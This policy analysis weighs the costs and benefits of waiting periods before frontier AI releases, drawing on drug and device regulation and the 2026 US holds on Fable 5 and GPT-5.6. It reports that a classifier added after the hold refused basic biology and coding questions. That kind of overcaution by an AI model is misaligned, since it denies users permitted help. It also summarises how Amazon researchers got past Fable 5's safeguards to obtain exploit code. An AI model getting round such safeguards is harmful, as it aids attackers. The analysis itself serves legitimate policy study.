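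Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla also signed the letter, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and the open-model research group EleutherAI. The letter opposes banning open weights and warns against "premature restrictions", but it doesn't mention a waiting period. Signatories could accept a short wait for a few very capable models without contradicting the letter, although some would probably call that premature too.

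Other groups want more active support for open models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve access to them, citing lower costs for many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for US open weights. Researchers are less united. *Open Technical Problems* favours a mix of open and proprietary models, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment.

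A review with secret criteria and no deadline is riskiest for small developers, because a well-connected company can ask an official what is happening and a start-up often can't. An objection window with published thresholds would reduce that advantage, because a start-up could find out when it could release its model without knowing anyone in Washington.

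## What is lost when a useful product arrives later?

Each day a developer has to hold back a new model, users lose the extra benefit it would have given them over the models they already have. If that benefit is worth b dollars a day and the wait lasts W days, the delay costs b × W dollars. This is usually far less than the total benefit of AI, so a short review can be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the chance of a very large accident. Experience with medicines and medical devices suggests that a fixed wait of a few weeks does much less damage than a review with no clear end.

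When a model is released later, users lose its improvement over existing models, which they can keep using during the wait. Suppose existing models are worth $1 billion a day to their users, and Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would raise that to $1.05 billion. A 30-day wait would cost users $50 million a day, or $1.5 billion in total. Using the total benefit of AI, $1.05 billion a day, would give $31.5 billion, which is 21 times the correct figure.

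Users rarely switch to a new model on its first day. If they start adopting Heron a month later, they also reach full use a month later. The loss is therefore about 30 days of Heron at full use, rather than the lighter use of its first 30 days, so b should be measured at full use.

When users have no good substitute, a new product's extra benefit is close to its total benefit. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. Delaying an AI model that could do something equally valuable for the first time would forgo very large benefits. However, a model with new abilities is also more likely than a minor update to have new dangers.

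Mulligan adds that before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a treatment, many patients turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe or useless. Similarly, some people who can't get Heron might use a model with weaker safeguards, which would add to the harm from the delay.

### A break-even calculation

A wait is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it delays. If an accident would do H dollars of harm and the review lowers its probability by Δp, the condition is Δp × H > b × W, or Δp > bW/H.

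The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. If the product's extra benefit is $50 million a day, a 30-day wait costs $1.5 billion. If the possible harm is $1 trillion, the review has to cut the probability of that harm by more than 0.15 percentage points to justify that cost, for instance from 1% to below 0.85%. At $10 million per life, $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths.

| What changes from the example | Cost of the wait | Break-even cut in probability, in percentage points |
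|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.5 billion | 0.15 |
| Wait of 21 days | $1.05 billion | 0.105 |
| Wait of 90 days | $4.5 billion | 0.45 |
| Extra benefit of $5 million a day | $150 million | 0.015 |
| Extra benefit of $500 million a day | $15 billion | 1.5 |
| Harm of $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 15 |
| Harm of $100 billion | $1.5 billion | 1.5 |
| Harm of $10 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.015 |

Doubling the wait has the same effect as doubling the daily benefit or halving the harm. But the wait is known and varies only about fourfold between proposals, while plausible estimates of the harm vary by a factor of thousands. The answer therefore depends mostly on how bad an accident could be, and then on how much better the new model is than the old ones.

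Preventing small harms can't justify this wait. Even a review certain to prevent $1 billion of damage, the threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, would save less than the wait costs.

The calculation also depends on how much the review lowers the risk. It lowers the risk only if the model has a dangerous flaw, the testers find it in time, and someone fixes it or holds the model back. If those probabilities are 1%, 50% and 60%, the review cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points, twice the break-even figure. If the testers find only one flaw in five, the cut is 0.12 points and the wait isn't worth it. If nobody acts on what the testers find, the wait only postpones any accident by 30 days.

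Covering too many models also makes a rule harder to justify. Suppose ten models have to wait, at a cost of $1.5 billion each, but only one of them could cause a trillion-dollar accident. The waits cost $15 billion in total, so to break even, the review has to cut that one model's risk of such an accident by 1.5 percentage points. This is a good reason to apply a wait only to the few most capable models.

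### Cyber defence

Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that a model like Mythos can help both attackers and defenders. Cybersecurity therefore needs a separate calculation, because holding back such a model keeps it from people who would repair software flaws and also from people who would exploit them.

A hold does the most damage when attackers already have something as good, since then only the defenders go without. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare at once for models specialised in cyberattacks, which it expected within months (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). If the alliance was right, defenders need better tools soon.

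Early release to trusted partners avoids most of this problem. Suppose Heron can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If everyone gets Heron on 1 March, attackers and defenders start looking on the same day. If software makers get it on 1 March and everyone else on 31 March, the makers have a 30-day head start and may have fixed 600 of the flaws before attackers can use Heron to find them.

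But many defenders wouldn't be partners. A hospital, or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, would probably have to rely on other people's patches, and a patch protects a hospital only after its staff install it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October and cites a report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched. People already struggling to keep up with known flaws gain less from finding new ones a month sooner and more from having a month to install patches.

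A law would also have to allow this kind of early release. The definition of release in Warner's July bill might cover giving a model to outside partners. Unless the bill exempted them, those partners could have to wait 21 days like everyone else.

### Evidence from medicines and devices

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of pre-market rules. The rule he studied had replaced a system much like an objection window. From 1938, a US drug company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA unless the agency rejected it. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for FDA approval before selling it.

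Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) describes how Peltzman tested whether doctors before 1962 had often prescribed useless new drugs. If they had, demand for those drugs should have dropped as they learned from experience. Peltzman compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on drugs that didn't work. He also found that companies introduced far fewer new drugs after 1962 and faced less competition.

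Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law saved consumers about $100 million a year in spending on ineffective drugs. He estimated that it also cost them $300–400 million a year in lost drugs and information and $50 million a year in higher prices, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year. He also compared the cost of an occasional drug disaster with that of delaying major treatments. Seidman calls this comparison highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law would prevent or which treatments it would delay.

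The number of new drugs fell, but the cause is disputed. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, count 233 new chemical entities in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71. Critics of Peltzman thought that companies might have run out of easy discoveries. To test this, Grabowski and Vernon compared the US with Britain, where companies faced the same scientific limits but less regulation. The cost of developing a drug rose in both countries, but more in the US, where they estimated that regulation alone had roughly doubled it.

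This evidence counts against licensing and proof of effectiveness more than against an objection window. In the late 1950s, under the 60-day rule, companies were introducing new chemical entities at a record rate of more than 50 a year. But opponents of a window can point out that reviews took seven months on average, more than three times the nominal limit.

The 60-day rule also had a large gap, because companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for research. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used the rule to keep thalidomide off the US market because the manufacturer hadn't tested it adequately, but about 20,000 American patients still received the drug from doctors who had research supplies. Ten babies were born with deformities after their mothers took thalidomide from these supplies early in pregnancy. An AI rule that exempts trusted partners or internal deployment could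 have a similar gap if those users don't take enough care.

The evidence on medical devices is more favourable to testing. Grennan and Town (2020) studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. Between 2004 and 2013, the EU required stent makers to show that a new stent was safe, while the US also required evidence that it worked, often from large clinical trials. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

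Grennan and Town estimated how much doctors valued better information, using hundreds of thousands of monthly records of a product's price and sales at a hospital. In their model, each month of trials adds the same amount of precision, so the early months reduce uncertainty the most. The best policy in the model required 16 or 17 months more testing than the EU did, which raised the total benefit to patients and producers by 4 to 6%. US rules were statistically indistinguishable from this optimum, even though they kept many products out.

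The optimum changed greatly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Best length of testing beyond EU rules | Gain over EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 months | 3.9–6.3% |
| Trials cost twice as much | 7–17 months | 2.4–6.3% |
| No earlier stents on the market | 7–8 months | 3.7–5.4% |
| Quality of new stents half as uncertain | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
| Quality of new stents twice as uncertain | 18–19 months | 10.2–13.1% |
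| Trials one-fifth as informative | 0–1 months | 0–0.1% |
| Trials five times as informative | 9–11 months | 12.6–14.5% |

The ranges depend on how many companies give up when testing becomes more expensive. The result for a market with no earlier stents supports the point about extra benefit, since patients lose more from a delay when they have no alternative.

For AI, the most important assumption is probably how much testers learn. A short wait could be very valuable if a government laboratory can discover a model's main dangers in 30 days, but the best wait is close to zero if its tests reveal little.

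Other research on devices favours lighter rules. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared device types for which the FDA relaxed its requirements with types for which it didn't. Deregulation increased the number and quality of new devices, especially from small companies with little experience of regulation. But those were established device types, whose risks the FDA already knew fairly well. In a survey covered by MedCity News, device companies said American patients waited two years longer than patients elsewhere. That is more than twice the delay Grennan and Town measured for stents, and the companies had an interest in describing the process as slow.

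Little of this applies directly to a 30-day wait with release by default. The delays in these studies lasted months or years, and companies had to pay for trials that cost about $1.6 million a month for a high-risk device. Under a simple wait, an AI developer would have to provide the model but not prove that it was useful. Patents also matter less. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that a longer assessment uses up part of a device's patent life. An AI developer that keeps working during each wait can still sell every model for just as long, unless a rival overtakes it first.

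The trade-off between information and access also applies to AI, but AI differs in two ways that affect how much testing is best. First, developers can learn a great deal from how people use an AI model after release. In Grennan and Town's model, if doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, the best policy would be to require no extra trials, and the total benefit would rise by up to 18%. For ordinary faults, such as wrong answers, it therefore makes sense to release an AI model and fix it later. Second, some faults could cause a catastrophe, and fixing those after release doesn't work, especially if the developer has published the weights.

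The other difference is who gets hurt. Peltzman's study and Grennan and Town's both inferred a product's value from what doctors chose to buy. A bad stent mainly harms the patient who receives it, so doctors have reason to care about its quality. A hacker who uses an AI model to attack a hospital harms people who never bought the model, and what the hacker would pay for it doesn't reflect that harm. A study of AI that used the same method would therefore undervalue testing.

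### Fixed delays and uncertain ones

Companies can plan for a delay if they know how long it will last. Suppose a start-up has enough cash for 90 days after it finishes a model. It can survive a review that always takes 30 days. If reviews instead take 10 days nine times out of ten and 210 days otherwise, the average is still 30 days, but the start-up has a one in ten chance of going bankrupt. Investors will want a higher return for taking that risk, so even start-ups whose reviews turn out to be short will pay more for capital.

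*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews research on several industries. It finds mixed evidence about whether regulation itself discourages innovation, but consistent evidence that uncertainty about the rules does, especially among small companies. A company may reasonably wait for clear rules before making an investment it can't recover. Some companies also respond by lobbying or keeping their plans flexible, which is easier for large ones.

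The best evidence on review times comes from medical devices. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, found that among high-risk devices approved in the US from 1977 to 2007, the first device of a kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) under review than the next one. The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. If the cost rises in proportion to the delay, a 30-day delay would add about 1% to that total.

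Stern found that new technology explained little of the difference. When the FDA created a new category for a modified heart defibrillator, the first device in that category still took longer, although the agency had understood defibrillators for years. Companies' uncertainty about what to submit and how the agency would judge it mattered more. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA had published its criteria after approving several products. Approvals after publication were about 40% faster, or 6.1 months.

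Small companies seem to have avoided the less predictable reviews that came with being first to market. Stern found that financially constrained companies made up a 25 to 52% smaller share of the first heart-device makers to enter a market than of those that followed. This is consistent with their being unable to afford the risk, but they may also have lacked the money to invent a new kind of device.

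*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* finds a similar effect in nanomedicine, which uses tiny particles to treat disease. Uncertainty about the FDA's approach slowed the move from research to practical use, particularly for the newest topics, apparently because companies held back. CERRE's *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026) recommends letting companies resolve such doubts with regulators before they release their products.

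None of these studies directly compares a fixed 30-day wait with an uncertain one. Stern's result comes closest, but publishing the criteria made reviews shorter as well as clearer, so it is hard to tell how much companies valued the clarity. Still, the evidence suggests the same conclusion as the start-up example.

By this standard, the 21-day wait in Warner's July bill is quite easy to plan for, an objection window is harder, and a case-by-case hold with no end date is the hardest. Congress could make an objection window more predictable by publishing the tests in advance, limiting the grounds for objection and capping the total time the countdown can be paused.

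### Does safety support adoption?

Supporters of a wait reply that an accident could delay useful AI by much more than 30 days, because customers might stop trusting AI products and legislators might pass much harsher rules. If so, a review that prevents the accident also protects the benefits that opponents want people to have sooner.

Stents provide the best evidence that testing can increase use. As a stent's US trial went on, European doctors used that stent more, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents that weren't in US trials. Grennan and Town estimate that with no testing at all, the share of patients receiving a stent would fall from 24% to 12.5%. They observed the pattern among European doctors, but this estimate goes well beyond their data because both regions always required some testing.

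Thalidomide supports the fear that an accident will lead to harsher rules. The disaster happened mostly outside the US, but it helped to persuade Congress to replace the 60-day rule with licensing, and far fewer new drugs followed. A company that prefers a short window to a permit system therefore has good reason to worry about an accident anywhere in its industry. But a national window may not prevent stricter laws even when it keeps a dangerous product out of the country, since the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market and Congress tightened the law anyway.

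Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that a broad public backlash against AI helped to define November's midterm elections. But voters were also angry about data centres and Silicon Valley's political influence, and a month of testing before release would address neither.

The stent evidence also applies less well to AI because heart specialists read trial results, while most people who use a chatbot don't know who tested it. A test for dangerous abilities wouldn't tell them whether the model gives good answers, and Warner's July bill wouldn't require the NSA to publish its findings. A wait could prevent an accident even if the results aren't published, but it's unlikely to persuade customers to trust a model unless they can find out how it did.

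## What happened when US releases were held back in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government twice kept finished frontier models from most people who wanted them. The Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release, and the White House persuaded OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, two days less than the 21-day wait in Warner's July bill. But nobody knew on the first day how long either hold would last, and the developers complained more about the lack of a clear process than about the length of the holds. In November Anthropic delayed some of its own work to improve safety, and its share price rose.

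| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 worldwide and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its directive, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 25 June | News breaks that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to approved partners; the government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
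| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

### Why did Fable 5 go offline?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public and refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refuses fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

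The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It used export-control law to bar every foreign national from both models, including people living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* criticizes the letter for giving no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

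The trouble began when researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

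RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, relays a more alarming account, in which the technique opened up Mythos 5 in a way that threatened national security and made the White House worry about China's access to the model. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied China little, because a Chinese model could already do the same work. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but the directive contained no details that outsiders could check it against.

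In RANE's version, officials reportedly pulled a model from the market partly to keep it away from China. This runs counter to the race argument made by opponents of a waiting period, who say that delay helps China.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also mentioned Anthropic's promises, which according to 9to5Mac were to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for later releases. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

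Mythos 5 returned first. About 100 approved US organisations got it back after 14 days, while Anthropic was still negotiating for its other partners, including those abroad. These organisations had the strongest claim to the model because they were using it to look for flaws in their own systems, yet they lost access because of a bypass in the public version's safeguards.

Some of the drawbacks continued after 1 July. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more heavily. A hold can therefore make a product less useful as well as delay it.

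Holding back a release can also get a problem fixed. Anthropic trained the classifier and government testers at CAISI tested it, all in less than three weeks. That is encouraging for supporters of a 21-day or 30-day review, although training a classifier is a much smaller job than retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability.

Anthropic thinks disputes like this one will recur until companies and governments agree on how serious a given bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a bypass on four things:

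- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A technique that anyone could copy from a website and that made the model write working attacks on hospital networks on the first try would score high on at least three. An objection window needs something like this scale, because a regulator that can object to any bypass could object to every model. Anthropic says perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any developer at present.

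### How did the White House limit GPT-5.6?

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked a US company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the government made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

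OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but objected to it publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this wasn't the company's preferred long-term model and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad, and shouldn't become the default. This is the innovation argument, made by a company that was itself waiting for a wider release. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as wanting to develop "a repeatable process for future model releases" with the administration, so the company seems to have objected to this kind of hold but not to every kind of review.

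The approved partners could use GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. General release followed in July, so the preview lasted between five and 35 days. Altman had hoped for about two weeks.

Even that may overstate how much OpenAI lost because of the White House. The company continued testing during the preview, and it might have given a model this good at hacking to trusted partners first anyway. OpenAI's customers also lost less than Anthropic's, because they had never had GPT-5.6 and could keep using its predecessor.

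### Who chooses the early users?

In July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners could use new models early. Quartz, citing CNBC, said OpenAI and Anthropic had previously chosen these partners themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar group called Daybreak. They would now need government approval before including a partner in a launch.

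A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Dealings with AI companies were voluntary, the official said, and "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." That account fits the June executive order, which rules out mandatory preclearance, but not the Fable directive, which Anthropic had to obey within hours. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product on a Friday evening may also find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

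It is unclear how much power Gold Eagle has. CNBC's report relies on one unnamed person, and Quartz's article wrongly says that Fable 5 was still restricted. If the report is accurate, the programme would matter most to defenders. Suppose Heron's developer wants to give the model to 200 software makers a month before everyone else. Under Gold Eagle, a software maker that had the developer's agreement might still have to wait for an official's approval. Officials would then be licensing early access, even if general release remained the developer's decision.

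Officials settled the broader framework for reviewing new models in August, and the White House was still keeping it secret in October. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The release dates don't show whether a review delayed any of them.

Working out how long government review delayed a release would take at least three more dates for each model: when the developer finished it, when government testers received it and when they were done. Suppose Heron is finished on 1 March, and the government reviews it until 31 March, when it launches. The review has delayed the release by 30 days if the developer was ready to launch on 1 March, but by only six if the developer would have spent until 25 March on its own safety tests anyway. Outsiders can't tell which happened because they see only the launch date.

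The secrecy therefore prevents opponents from showing that the reviews are slowing American companies down, and supporters from showing that they are harmless. Publishing the three dates after each launch would not help an attacker.

### Did the June holds help Chinese developers?

Two prominent Chinese models came out around this time. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, after Fable 5 had returned.

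The holds can't explain how good either model was. Training a frontier model takes months, so Z.ai and Moonshot must have done most of the work before 12 June. At most, GLM-5.2 faced slightly less competition in its first two weeks, when customers could still buy several better American models, including Opus 4.8.

The Fable hold also did not shorten the US lead as measured by release dates, because Fable 5's release date is still 9 June. Measured by what people could use, the 19-day hold equals about 10% of CAISI's 187-day estimate of the lead. The hold also interrupted any distillation of Fable 5.

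Usage figures would be better evidence, because they could show whether customers switched to Chinese models. The OpenRouter figures given earlier can't show this, because the January and August figures cover different groups of models.

A proper test would compare Anthropic's daily usage before 12 June, during the hold and after 1 July with that of a US company whose models stayed on sale. If Anthropic lost customers only to other US companies, the hold hurt Anthropic without helping China. The race argument would have much stronger support if both companies' shares of usage fell during those 19 days, especially if the customers didn't come back.

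Evidence about investors is limited. In June, some expected government intervention to depress the value of AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November, five months after losing its best model for 19 days, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The hold clearly didn't permanently deter investors. They might have paid even more without it, but the size of any discount is guesswork because a lot else happened to Anthropic and to AI in those five months.

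*Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a different risk, that when Washington cuts off other countries' access to the best American models, those countries have a strong incentive to build their own or turn to other suppliers. This is a good argument against the Fable directive, which singled out foreigners. It is a much weaker argument against a rule like Warner's, which would make American and foreign customers wait the same 21 days.

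### What did Anthropic delay in November?

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of his essay on slowing AI development. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks, but many headlines said it had delayed its next release by that long. The mix-up probably arose because the essay also describes a pause on releases.

| What Anthropic is delaying | For how long | Who has to wait |
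|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | The teams building that model |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough | Customers |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While it tested further and strengthened monitoring | Its own staff |
| Using each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Its own researchers |

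Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the pause delayed some launches because the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Eadicicco (2026) also reports this pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It is the closest of the four to a pre-release wait, but it ends when Anthropic meets its own standard, and no regulator has a say. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the pretraining delay doesn't affect the models customers already have.

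Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the pretraining delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his argument that six weeks is a long delay. By his account, only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is 12 to 23% of that lead over Chinese models, so by his figures he was risking about as much of it as a 45-day wait would.

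One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks refining them. The staff moves are stronger evidence that the delay was real. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

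The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. How much this reduced the risk depends on how many of the issues an intruder could have used to steal a model.

### How much would these delays slow AI down?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has added some of Anthropic's delays to its model of how AI progress might accelerate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect seems to be small because Anthropic's other research continues. By January its researchers will have better methods to use in the run, and they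 can keep improving existing models in the meantime.

The 14-day wait has a bigger effect because Anthropic would repeat it with every new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

| Delay | Milestone | Estimated setback | Estimate by |
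|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks before one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
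| 60-day wait before use in research | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait before use in research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait before use in research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

These are medians of very wide ranges from a single model of a process nobody has seen. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, assumptions he considers generous.

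Still, the pattern is consistent with the total delay expected from repeated waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control, so six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. That assumes research stops completely during each wait. If researchers work at half speed with the previous model, the total is 42 days, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

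All three think the waits are too short. Someone worried about China could take the same numbers as a warning, since a 126-day setback is about two-thirds of the 187-day lead that CAISI estimates.

Anthropic isn't willing to take on that burden alone. Häggström criticises Amodei for proposing 60 to 90 days as law while adopting only 14 himself. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A federal rule would ease the pressure from US competitors but not from Chinese ones.

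### Why did Anthropic's shares rise?

On the day the essay came out, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. People who expect investors to react badly to any delay would have predicted a fall.

But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was volatile. It had dipped below its offering price of $83 the week before, then recovered to about $92 before Amodei published anything, a rise of more than 10% in a few days. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The company didn't confirm them and some experts thought they were overblown, but an investor who believed them had a good reason to buy.

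Investors had little to fear from the delay itself, because it didn't take any product off the market and Anthropic can end it at any time. A delay of the same length is riskier for shareholders when a regulator controls it. At most, the price shows that news of a paused release and a postponed training run didn't cause an obvious sell-off.

### How close were these holds to a fixed wait?

If Warner's 21-day rule had been law and Anthropic had given the NSA its models on 9 June, the day it actually released them, Fable 5 would have come out on 30 June, one day before its actual return. Customers would have waited about as long, but they could have known the date in advance, and none would have started using Fable 5 and then lost it over a weekend.

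The 21-day wait might not have delayed Fable's release at all if it had started when government testers first received the model. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch.

An earlier dispute between the government and Anthropic makes the Fable case harder to interpret. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic. But the White House also restrained OpenAI two weeks later, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation.

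Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models afterwards, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei repeats the request in his November essay and extends it to training and internal deployment. Lifland also supports the power, but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of assessing these risks is so immature. In the argument over Amazon's report, for example, the two sides agreed that the bypass existed but disagreed about whether it mattered.

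The report also shows the limits of testing before release. Hours of testing hadn't led anyone to stop the launch, yet Amazon's findings led the government to act within three days of the release. Either the earlier testers missed the technique or they saw something similar and thought it harmless. A longer wait with the same testers might have changed nothing, and bringing in Amazon's researchers before the launch would probably have helped more than waiting another month.

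## Did these arguments remove waiting periods from state bills and the EU code of practice?

These arguments probably did not remove any waiting periods, because no earlier version of California's SB 1047 or SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 or the European Union's code of practice appears to have contained one. Even if one had, an argument would count as decisive only if the people who removed the waiting period gave that argument as their reason and no other reason would have been enough. Arguments about innovation did help to defeat or weaken other provisions, including bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and compulsory outside audits.

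Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, finishes it on 1 March and honestly believes it is safe. It could release Heron that day under any of these texts:

| Text | Earliest release | When the main document is due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | 1 March | Statement to the Attorney General by 31 March |
| SB 53, as signed | 1 March | Transparency report published by 1 March |
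| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 1 March | Safety protocol published by 1 March |
| EU code, final text | 1 March | Report to the AI Office by 1 March, or in some cases about 22 March |

### What did SB 1047 require before release?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The April draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to judge their models for themselves before training any with more than 10^26 operations. They had to decide whether they could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as making it much easier to build a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

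A developer that could rule this out sent a certification, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer that couldn't had to write a safety protocol, test the model after training and be able to shut it down. It could then release the model with safeguards unless an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

None of these steps required the developer to wait for the Division to reply. The draft's 30-day period was a filing deadline rather than a waiting period. After testing a finished model, the developer had until 30 days after release to submit its certification. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the same deadline for a statement to the Attorney General.

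The final text also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban covered internal deployment as well, so a developer could use such a model only for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

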